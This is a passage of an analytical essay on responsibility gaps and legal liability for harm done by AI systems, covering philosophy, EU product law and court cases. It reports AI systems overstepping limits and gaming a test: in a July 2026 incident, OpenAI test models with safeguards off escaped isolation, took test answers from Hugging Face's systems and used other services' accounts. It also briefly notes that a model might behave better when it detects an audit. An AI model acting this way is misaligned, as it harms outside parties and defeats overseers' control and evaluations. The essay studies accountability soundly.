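Königs's second challenge is that responsibility gaps would do little harm even if they existed. Developers would still have reason to take care, despite fears that they would stop if they could not be blamed, because the gap does not protect careless developers from blame, claims for damages or punishment. In response to Sparrow's point about respect, Königs says that an army can honour the dead in other ways, such as building monuments. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, using them might show more respect than refusing to.

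Huzeyfe Demirtas defends a similar view in a 2023 thesis, which Champagne quotes. Suppose a soldier takes all reasonable precautions before shooting an arrow into a war zone, and it kills the wrong person. The soldier is not responsible for the death, and Demirtas thinks the same is true of a soldier who deploys an AI system with equal care, since things sometimes go wrong despite every precaution.

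Champagne's main answer is that the term "responsibility gap" already implies a problem, as "calamity" does. This shows little about the world, and Königs had anticipated it. He says that if a gap must be problematic by definition, then there are no gaps. Champagne's reply to the arrow example is stronger. An arrow goes wrong only by missing, but an autonomous weapon can work exactly as designed and still choose the wrong victim. Champagne compares such a weapon to a cartoon revolver loaded with little cowboys who decide for themselves where to fly, and he doubts that we would issue that revolver to the police.

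Königs's argument about incentives also has a practical weakness, because it assumes that outsiders can tell careless developers from careful ones. When a company keeps its test results secret and nobody can explain the model's output, a careless developer can claim that the harm was unforeseeable, and that claim is hard to refute. Poor evidence can therefore affect incentives in much the same way as a real gap. The records and tests discussed earlier would reduce this effect.

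Some philosophers welcome responsibility gaps. *Responsibility Gaps* summarises John Danaher's argument that handing tragic choices to a machine can spare people the anguish of making them. But if a hospital lets software choose which patient gets the last bed, the people who set the software's criteria should still have to defend those criteria.

In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), Oimann and Tollon connect the debate over responsibility gaps to much older disputes about responsibility, particularly about how much reactions such as resentment and gratitude matter.

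### A problem without a gap

Several critics agree that AI makes blame harder to assign but think "gap" is the wrong word. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp argue that the real task is to build machines whose level of risk is morally acceptable. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2025), argues that there is too much responsibility rather than too little. On this view, the loan case is difficult because the officer, the bank, the developer and the data broker may all be responsible, and somebody has to determine each one's share.

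The best answer to Kiener is that many small shares of responsibility may not add up to enough. If four parties each made a minor mistake and the applicant lost her home, mildly criticizing each of them may seem inadequate. The survey *Responsibility Gaps* defines a gap in this way, as a mismatch between the responsibility a case seems to call for and the amount anyone actually bears. Königs counts only cases in which nobody is responsible at all. The ferry disaster was a responsibility gap by the survey's definition but not by Königs's, so some of the disagreement about how common gaps are comes from the definitions.

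The critics are mostly right about blame for present AI systems, because somebody usually chose to release or use a system without good evidence that it was fit for the job, which is an ordinary fault. Cases in which everyone took proper care do exist, but they are harder to find.

### Taking responsibility without fault

In *Mind the Gap*, Trystan Goetze (2022) argues that computing professionals should take responsibility for what their systems do, even when they are not at fault, because they are morally entangled with the results. The philosopher Bernard Williams gives the example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. We do not blame the driver, but we would think badly of him if he felt no more involved than a bystander and drove on. Similarly, an engineer whose system has hurt someone should help explain what happened and put it right.

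This approach gives victims some of what they want without pretending that a blameless person is guilty. But it depends on people being willing to come forward, and the deployer of the matplotlib agent, for example, never gave their name. An apology can also be empty. *Responsibility Gaps* asks whether a new chief executive can really apologise for conduct they had no part in, and notes the view that nobody can take on blame simply by choosing to.

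In *Faultless responsibility* (2016), Luciano Floridi considers networks of people and programs whose separate actions are harmless but together cause harm. By default, he would assign full moral responsibility to every participant whose action helped cause the outcome, whatever they intended and whether or not they volunteered to accept it. A participant could then override the default by showing why it should be excused. In the loan case, the broker, developer, bank and officer would all start out responsible, which would give them a reason to check on one another beforehand.

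The default could be harsh. A volunteer who wrote a small piece of free software now used in thousands of AI systems would start out as responsible as the companies that profit from it. *Closing the Responsibility Gap* proposes a narrower rule that assigns responsibility mainly by how much prior control people had and what benefits they expected. This would place most of the responsibility on the bank and the developer, and little on the volunteer or the loan officer.

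A proposal from Pusan National University, described in EMSNow's *Pusan National University Study Reveals Need for a Shared Responsibility*, would also give AI systems a share of the duties. This is risky because an AI system has no money to pay a victim, and a company may try to avoid any duties the system cannot perform.

These schemes set out who must explain a harm, repair it and prevent it from happening again, which is often what victims most need, even though no culprit may exist. The schemes must also be enforceable against powerful companies. In an interview with The Irish Times, *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023), Matthias said that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

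### Blame in the wrong place

In practice, people often do find someone to blame, but it may be the wrong party. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls one such mistake a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame despite having had little control, protecting the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

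In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her and did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and had reduced the crew from two people to one. The sole operator was looking at her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment.

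The operator was partly at fault, since her job was to watch the road. But Uber had asked her to stay alert for hours beside a machine that almost never needed help, which people are known to do badly. The investigators criticised both her and the company, but only she faced criminal charges. A loan officer who is expected to catch the errors of a system she cannot question is in a similar position, as is Sparrow's commanding officer. A rule that requires "human oversight" can therefore create a crumple zone unless the person has enough time, information and authority to overrule the system.

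Blame can also shift the other way, from people to the machine. Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham (2019) call this *agency laundering*. An organisation acts through a technology and lets the technology obscure the organisation's responsibility, making it harder for others to demand an account of what it did.

For example, in December 2020, only seven of the more than 1,300 resident doctors at Stanford's hospitals were on the list for the first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine, although many of them treated COVID patients. When the residents protested, a manager told them that the algorithm had clearly not worked right. Eileen Guo and Karen Hao reported in *This is the Stanford vaccine algorithm that left out frontline doctors* (2020) that the algorithm was a simple formula, written by people, that gave staff points for things such as their age and job. It used no machine learning, and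 anyone could have checked its results before the doses went out. The hospital later took full responsibility for the errors.

There was no responsibility gap at Stanford, because identifiable people had chosen the formula and approved the list. Talk of an algorithm made their role harder to see for a while. The makers of a learning system would have had a better excuse, since they could truthfully have said they did not know why it ranked people as it did. Tsamados and colleagues report a warning against giving organisations an incentive to build complex systems to shirk responsibility.

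Calling AI systems autonomous makes it easier to avoid blame. An article on AIhub argues that people deflect responsibility when they mistake an agent's ability to work unaided for moral agency, while the workers behind the system remain exposed to liability. A company that says "the agent decided" may be correctly describing how the output arose, but the company still chose to give the agent the task, the tools and the access.

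## Legal liability for harm done by AI systems

A court can order a company to pay for a harm without deciding that anyone deserves moral blame. *Liability* is a legal duty to compensate, and it can arise from carelessness, from selling a defective product, or from a relationship with whoever did the damage. For instance, an employer normally has to pay when its delivery driver carelessly causes a crash at work, even if it chose, trained and supervised the driver well. Victims who can prove what the law requires may therefore receive compensation even where philosophers see a responsibility gap.

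### Three routes to compensation

Suppose a company sells online storage with an AI agent that tidies customers' files. It built the agent on a model it rents from a developer. A customer asks the agent to remove duplicates, and it permanently deletes the only copies of her family photographs and medical records. Her contract probably caps what the company owes her. Outside the contract, she has three main routes to compensation, though the details vary by country.

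| Route | What she must prove | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed her a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused her loss | Nobody may know what a careful company would have done differently, or whether it would have saved the files |
| Product liability | The product was defective and the defect caused her loss, whether or not anyone was careless | A wrong output may not count as a defect, and each company can say that the other's part failed |
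| Liability for another's acts | Somebody committed a wrong while acting for the company | Software is not a legal person, so strictly it cannot commit a wrong |

American judges sometimes test for negligence with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose the storage company has 100,000 customers, and a wrongful deletion costs a customer £5,000. If each customer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of one in any year, the expected loss is £50,000 a year, and the company was careless not to spend £20,000 on backups. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is only £5,000 and the company was not careless. Developers seldom know such rates for a particular use, so the two sides can argue about P at length.

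*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) argues that the usual search for fault assumes human actors, sequential decisions and traceable causes, and that AI agents break all three assumptions. This is too pessimistic about the storage company, because the customer does not have to explain why the model mistook her photographs for duplicates if she can show that a careful company would have kept deleted files for 30 days. A claim against the developer is much harder, because she would have to identify a better way of training the model and show that it would have prevented this deletion.

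Under product liability, a claimant does not have to prove that the developer was careless, but does have to prove that the product was defective. This is harder for an AI model than for a hammer whose head flies off, because a model that makes one mistake in 10,000 may be working as well as its developer expected. Many American courts ask the claimant to describe a safer design, which is easy for a storage service that could add a recycle bin for deleted files, but close to impossible for a model with billions of parameters. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit adds that product liability law developed around physical goods, and American courts have not settled when software counts as a product.

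Under the third route, a court could ask whether an employee who deleted the files would have been negligent, and hold the company to the same standard. This suits the customer best, since the court can judge the deletion without looking inside the model. But it makes only the company the agent was working for liable. The developer supplied a part, and a supplier is not usually liable for what a buyer does with it. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) likewise finds that liability gaps are widest for model developers.

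### Europe's new product law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), removes several of these obstacles. It replaces a 1985 law and expressly treats software as a product. It entered into force in December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so the older rules still govern systems sold before then.

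A company that sells an agent under its own name counts as the manufacturer, even if another firm built it. The maker of a defective component is liable too. If the model made the agent defective, the customer could claim the full amount from either the storage company or the developer, and leave them to divide it between themselves. Neither can rely on a contract term that limits what it owes her. If the developer is outside the EU, she can claim from its importer or authorised representative instead.

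The directive also makes the case easier to prove. Once the customer shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs, and to present it in a form she can understand. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.

A court must then presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

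- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use

A fourth presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The customer then need only show that a defect, or its link to her loss, is likely. The court must presume that defect or link, though the defendant may try to disprove it. The customer may not need this presumption, because deleting photographs that nobody asked the system to delete looks like an obvious malfunction.

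A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The developer of a neural network might argue that nobody could have found the fault by studying the parameters. This argument should usually fail, because the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect by any means, including testing, and accidental deletion by agents is a familiar problem. The relevant knowledge also includes what becomes known while the manufacturer controls the product, so a developer that still runs the model cannot rely on what people knew at its launch.

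The directive's main limit is the kind of loss it covers. Only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data that they do not use professionally. If the customer had been a dentist and the agent had deleted her patients' files, she would have no claim under the directive. The refused loan applicant would have no claim either, because a lost opportunity is not covered. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about agents that handle money. JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses its agent causes, and the directive does not change that.

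In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused a system's output. This could have helped people claim for losses that the product law doesn't cover, including discrimination. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the European Parliament argued in October 2026 over whether to revive it. Socialist and Green members called for a new liability act, while Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

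Kokalari confuses preventing harm with compensating for it. The AI Act lets authorities fine a company, but the fine does not go to the customer who lost her photographs. Much of the Act is also not yet in force. An "omnibus" package postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due in August 2026, and Medsker and Virmani expect meaningful enforcement in 2027 and 2028. The delay also weakens the product law, because a claimant cannot rely on a breach of safety rules that are not yet binding. However, Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and has asked several developers about their safety practices.

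### An airline's chatbot

The best-known ruling on liability for an AI system concerned a few hundred dollars. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the reduction after booking. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy, on another page of the same website, did not allow claims after travel.

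In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal said Air Canada was in effect arguing that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

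The tribunal did not need to know how the chatbot worked, because Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the answer. Its decision does not bind other courts, but legislators have begun to adopt the principle. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October 2026 a Connecticut law has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

### Software that screens job applicants

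Air Canada was dealing with its own customer, whereas *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in California in 2023, tests whether people can sue a software supplier they have no contract with. Derek Mobley and other job applicants allege that Workday's screening tools discriminated against them based on race, age and disability. Workday replies that employers, not Workday, decide whom to hire.

The court let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday (the company, not its software) was legally its customers' agent, meaning that it acted on their behalf. According to the law firm Akin, the judge found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. In June 2026 the judge, Rita Lin, went further under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that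 she reasoned that an agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities, so the claim need not depend on whether the employers are also liable.

The applicants rely mainly on *disparate impact*, which means that a practice disadvantages one group more than others, regardless of intent. Opacity is less of an obstacle to such a claim, because statistics on outcomes can establish the effect without explaining the model. Workday argued that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

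The current dispute is about whether the applicants can sue together. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to split up this group and to refuse wider classes that could include millions. Workday says that two companies built the three features at issue, that each customer enables and configures them, and that there is no evidence its AI scored these applicants. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

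These objections are reasonable, but they also show how a long supply chain protects a supplier. An applicant cannot see which features an employer switched on, and few people could afford a separate lawsuit to find out. In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a group. She thought common evidence could show whether the system disadvantaged people over 40, however much weight each employer gave its recommendations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Workday's records should now help show whether she was right. No court has yet found that the tools discriminated.

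### Suits against chatbot developers

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in a California court over his conversations with ChatGPT. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they claim both product liability and negligence, in each case for ChatGPT's design and for a failure to warn. If the court decides that a chatbot is not a product, the negligence claims survive. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that, for the product claims, the parents argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI has answered that Adam broke its terms of use. The family's lawyer, quoted by ThePrint, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT exactly as the company had programmed it to behave.

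Causation is the hardest part of a lawsuit that blames a chatbot for a suicide, because a suicide rarely has a single cause. But the claimants have better evidence than most people harmed by AI, since the transcripts show what the chatbot wrote and when.

In 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated Character.AI's chatbot app as a product for purposes of product liability law, but only for claims about the app's design, not for claims about the ideas it expressed. A claim about a missing age check would concern design. It is less clear how to classify a claim about a chatbot's tendency to agree with a distressed user, because developers shape that tendency in training but it appears only in words. The parties agreed to settle in early 2026, so no higher court has reviewed the distinction.

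More cases against OpenAI are pending. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man killing his mother and himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). On 14 October, eight state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated suits against the company. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts five private complaints in the same week. State officials can seek changes to a product as well as money, and they can sue without a bereaved family as plaintiff.

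### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was both developer and deployer in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, so nobody has to choose between the two when assigning liability. It built the models, designed the test conditions and ran the test. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had deliberately switched off safeguards that it uses in public products so that it could measure the models' full ability to carry out cyberattacks. The models took the answers to the test from Hugging Face's systems. One model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. According to a later update, the models had also used accounts on four other services during the incident.

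The European product law would not help Hugging Face because Hugging Face is a company, not a natural person, and because the prototype had not reached the market. Criminal law is also hard to apply. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, notes that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. In the same article, the law professor Gabriel Weil warns that agents could do things that would be crimes for a human, and that nobody could be liable under current law.

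Weil's warning is too broad if it includes negligence, which does not require intent. OpenAI could argue that it had isolated the models and they escaped through a previously unknown flaw. But courts generally require the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not its exact course, and this test was meant to produce attacks. Relying on one barrier with the safeguards off and no working monitor looks careless. Hugging Face's damages are less certain, because its losses may be mainly staff time and repairs, and many courts refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss.

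OpenAI's statement describes close cooperation with Hugging Face and does not mention compensation, so this incident may never lead to a court ruling. But it has influenced the debate over new laws. The Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak wants a European liability act to cover testing and development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

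### Lessons from animal law

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center propose sorting AI systems as medieval English law sorted animals, based on how dangerous a system is and whether a person or organisation can be held accountable for it. The examples below come from Farrar's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026) and the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026).

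| Class | Danger | Owner | Examples | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Known | Air Canada's chatbot; a New York City chatbot that told businesses they could take a cut of workers' tips | The owner |
| Pit bull | High | Known | A system that prioritises emergency patients or drives a car | The owner, who also faces closer regulation |
| Fox | Low | None | The matplotlib agent; an open model that thousands of people have copied and altered | Usually nobody, unless a creator was malicious or extremely careless |
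| Wolf | High | None | An agent that empties people's cryptocurrency wallets and answers to no one | Perhaps nobody |

The scheme is useful because it separates danger from ownership, and the law can change ownership. One way is to require agent identifiers, which Weinstock compares to dog collars. But some of the examples are in the wrong class. The matplotlib agent had a deployer who stayed anonymous, so it was a dog without a collar rather than a fox. Farrar presents the Hugging Face intrusion as a version of the wolf scenario, but the models involved had a very rich owner.

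Nichols had earlier compared AI with dogs in a law review note. The common law on animals offers a more exact rule than the four classes. Traditionally, the keeper of a wild animal was liable for any injury it caused, while a dog's owner was liable only if they already knew the dog was dangerous. Applied to AI, the second rule would excuse a careful developer the first time a system caused unexpected harm, but not the second. Developers would then have a reason not to look for dangers, unless the law also held them responsible for those that proper testing would have revealed.

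Weinstock also raises the possibility of making AI systems legal persons that can sue and be sued. An article whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) argues that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to modern companies and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders whom a court could question, prosecute or replace. If an AI system had no such officeholder and no money, the company that deployed it could shift liability onto it, and suing it would do nothing for the victim.

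### Other proposals for agents

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) would sort cases by how a person and an agent interacted. When someone uses the agent purely as a tool, ordinary law on defects and warnings would apply. When the two plan together, Yao draws on the rules for people who act in concert. The last category is "autonomous drift", in which the agent takes a course its user did not choose. The storage customer's case is drift if she asked the agent only to delete duplicates, but collaborative planning if she had approved a list of files that included the photographs, and a court would need a good log to tell which.

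Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* objects to all such schemes, arguing that nobody can foresee the complications, and would let judges adapt the existing law of agency case by case. *Moffatt* and *Mobley* support this approach, since both applied old doctrines to new software with little difficulty. But case law develops only when somebody sues and does not settle, and it can take years. *Mobley* is nearly four years old and has not reached trial.

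Two American proposals from autumn 2026 differ on whether liability should require fault. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, claimants would have to prove what limits would have been reasonable, although the developer holds most of the evidence. Trahan's draft would spare claimants that burden, but careful developers would pay more.

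### Whether developers could pay

Kokalari and others on the centre-right fear that stricter liability would hold back European companies. Van Sparrentak answers that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative. Her comparison fits a careless product but not the hospital AI system that makes fewer dosing errors than nurses do. If the developer had to pay for every death the system caused and earned nothing for the deaths it prevented, it might withdraw a product that saves lives. This danger is smaller than it looks because the hospital already pays for its nurses' negligence and would share its savings by paying more for the system. The European directive also gives small suppliers some relief by letting a manufacturer waive its right to recover money from a small company that supplied faulty software.

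A harder problem is that a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing £10 billion of damage. The expected harm is £10 million a year, so a safeguard that removed the risk for £1 million a year would be worth buying. But if the developer is worth only £100 million, that is the most it can lose. Its own expected loss is £100,000 a year, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no financial reason to buy the safeguard.

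The European directive lets member states set up schemes, preferably without public money, to compensate people harmed by companies that are insolvent. Such schemes make a developer more careful only if it contributes in proportion to its risk.

Compulsory insurance would in principle discourage risky AI development, since insurers would charge risky developers more. Insurance works well when losses are independent. If 10,000 companies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a £1 million loss each year, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year and set aside roughly £10 million. If they all rent the same model, one fault could hit all of them at once. The average cost is the same, but the insurer now needs £10 billion in reserve for a failure that may never happen. It would also need to know how likely that failure is, which tests on AI models can seldom establish for rare disasters.

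In a 2024 paper, Weil proposed charging companies for uninsurable risks before a disaster happens. When a system causes modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. Under that rule, the Hugging Face intrusion might have cost OpenAI far more than the repairs. Developers would have a reason to avoid near misses, but juries would have to estimate a risk that experts cannot measure.

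The Trump administration is relying on lawsuits rather than new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that making creators liable for what they build is the best guarantee of safety. Yet in October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents promptly and repair any harm. Victims can sue only if they learn what happened, and OpenAI was slow to tell them in the Medicare case.

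## How AI compares with other things that are hard to govern

Governments already accept many things that few people understand. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody knows, investors buy securities too complicated for most of them to analyse, and judges cannot fully explain their own decisions. If institutions can cope with these, AI may need only the same treatment.

### Medicines, aircraft, securities and officials

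| | Knowing how it behaves | Standard | Tracing a harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Trials measure the effects in a stated use, even if the mechanism is unknown | Benefits must outweigh risks for that use | The maker and batch are on record, but an illness may have other causes |
| Airliners | Engineers understand the physics and can calculate most loads | A catastrophic failure must have a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour | Flight recorders and independent investigators |
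| Complex securities | Contracts define every payment, but their value depends on events that are hard to predict | Mainly honest disclosure to buyers | Many firms handle each product |
| Human officials | Nobody can inspect their reasoning, but people have long experience of how officials behave | Law, precedent and professional codes | A named person made the decision |
| General-purpose AI models | Tests cover some uses of one version | Varies with the use, and people often dispute it | Several companies, changing versions and sometimes an anonymous deployer |

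Each of AI's difficulties has a precedent. Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise mood for over half a century without being sure why it works. Even well-understood machinery can fail. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software relied on a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Regulators' checks had failed to stop the aircraft from being certified. But the flight recorders helped investigators find the cause, regulators grounded the fleet worldwide, and Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors.

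The closest match to AI is probably the mortgage securities that banks sold before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled thousands of home loans, sold claims on the payments, and then bundled those claims again. Rating agencies' models underestimated the chance that many borrowers would default together. According to the official American inquiry, Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Lenders, banks and agencies blamed one another, and hardly any senior bankers faced criminal charges. AI's problems are therefore not entirely new, but this precedent is hardly reassuring. Unlike AI systems, the securities also had fixed written terms, so a patient analyst could work out which investors would take the first losses.

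A general-purpose AI model can be as poorly understood as lithium, a psychiatric drug whose mechanism is still unclear. It can also spread a shared error as widely as the credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis, and it can have some of the discretion of a public official. It usually lacks the stated use that a drug has and the independent investigators who examine airliner accidents.

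### The charge of a double standard

Some philosophers think regulators ask more of AI than they do of officials. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) objected to proposals, such as one from a House of Lords committee, to keep AI out of important decisions unless it could explain them fully. No judge or loan officer could pass that test, because people are often unaware of their prejudices and may think of their reasons after deciding. Appeals correct only some of these failings, since higher courts seldom overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was truthful.

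Even a worthless reason can satisfy people. In a 1978 experiment that Zerilli and colleagues cite, people queuing for a photocopier were more willing to let a stranger with five pages go first if the request included "because I have to make copies". The empty reason made no difference when the stranger had 20 pages, so people seem to examine reasons when more is at stake.

Zerilli and colleagues conclude that AI systems should give the kind of reasons people give, such as which factors counted most and what would have changed the result. The strictness of the standard should depend on the stakes, not on whether a human or a machine decides. Young (2022) describes later research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people demand more of algorithms than of people because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

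Zerilli and colleagues are right that human explanations are a poor benchmark, but equal transparency may still not justify equal trust. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, replies that human opacity is comparatively stable, uniform and safe. Nobody can see inside a judge's head, but courts have centuries of experience of how judges go wrong. AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data, so they may produce new forms of discrimination that are hidden in new ways. Hill relies partly on the fear that AI could destroy humanity, which many people reject, but the argument works without it. Facchini found that providers retire models within a year, which leaves little time to learn how each one tends to fail.

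Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms than for human officials because engineers can examine and change a machine's design, while nobody can redesign a person. One of their examples is the first 737 Max crash. Investigators needed to know that the software relied on a single sensor, and an explanation that it "believed" the nose was too high would not have helped them. The argument is convincing for software that people wrote by hand, but less so for neural networks, whose parameters explain little. A higher standard for neural networks therefore has to require things engineers can supply, such as test results and records of each run.

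It is also often said in reply that one model can affect millions of people, but a model does not necessarily make more mistakes than the many people who would otherwise make the same decisions. A model that wrongly refuses 2% of 500,000 loan applicants makes 10,000 mistakes, and 1,000 loan officers who each wrongly refuse 2% of 500 applicants together make the same number. The model's mistakes are harder to escape, as they are when employers all use one model, because an applicant whom one officer refuses may succeed with another officer but probably not with another copy of the model. However, one correction can reach every copy overnight. Regulators should therefore check a widely used model far more thoroughly than any one officer, which is consistent with the rule that standards should be stricter when the stakes are higher.

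### Evidence without explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine shows how people can trust something they cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons treating breast cancer long removed far more than the tumour, on the theory that taking more tissue would stop the cancer returning, until trials showed it was wrong. Where knowledge of causes is poor, London would trust careful testing over explanation, and he warns that rejecting an accurate AI model because nobody can explain how it works could lead to deaths.

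Critics often cite a study in which models predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The prediction was correct because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The researchers chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London answers that the prediction was right for patients who received the usual care and wrong only as a guide to who needed it, so a hospital should decide exactly what it wants a model for and test it for that purpose. This is a good answer, but the researchers noticed the problem because a readable model trained on the same data contained the asthma pattern as a written rule.

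London's argument has conditions. Regulators should limit a system to specific tasks, compare it with existing care in trials that measure patients' health, and keep checking it afterwards. Suppose a hospital wants to show that a system cuts serious errors from 2% of patients to 1%. By the usual statistical conventions, the number of patients it needs in each group is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

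where 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. A trial of 4,600 people is feasible for one system with one use. If the hospital used a general-purpose model for 50 such tasks, it would need 230,000 patients, and it might have to start again when the developer replaced the model.

Medicines are also used for unapproved purposes. A 2006 study estimated that such uses made up about a fifth of American prescriptions for common drugs. However, a doctor chooses each new use, and the drug itself does not change.

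American regulation of medical devices shows where London's approach works. Rost rates the Food and Drug Administration as strong on accountability for AI devices, because it reviews evidence before sale, collects reports of harm and can issue recalls. It can also approve planned changes to a device in advance. But by early 2025 it had authorised no device that used generative AI. London's argument is much stronger for a system that detects one eye disease than for a chatbot that answers whatever patients ask.

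### Discrimination in people and in software

Algorithms can also make discrimination easier to prove. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that a manager who discriminates can offer, perhaps sincerely, a respectable reason that nobody can check. But an investigator can find out what an algorithm was designed to predict, examine its training data, and resubmit an application with one detail changed.

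Experiments on human employers are much harder. The economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies and found that a distinctively Black name reduced the chance of a reply by about two percentage points. They could not make a manager forget an application and judge it again under another name, which Facchini could do with language models.

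Researchers can also judge people and software by the same measure. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, look for decisions that favour one group over similarly qualified members of another, whatever the intent. Suppose a bank turns down people from certain postcodes although their risk of default is no higher. If an analyst compares only applicants who share a postcode, the gap in approval rates between ethnic groups may vanish, because the postcode rule affects all of those applicants equally. Comparing applicants with the same estimated risk would reveal the gap.

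Kleinberg and colleagues' argument depends on somebody keeping the training data, the exact version of the model and an account of the designers' choices, and on investigators having the right to use them. To judge which applicants were similarly qualified, investigators also need reliable data on outcomes, which a bank lacks for people it refused. A deployer that rents a general-purpose model has few of these things. A free-text application may also hint at ethnicity in ways that no investigator thinks to vary, and a model that detects an audit may behave better during it. So algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect, but only where the law or the deployer has opened them to inspection.

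### Robodebt

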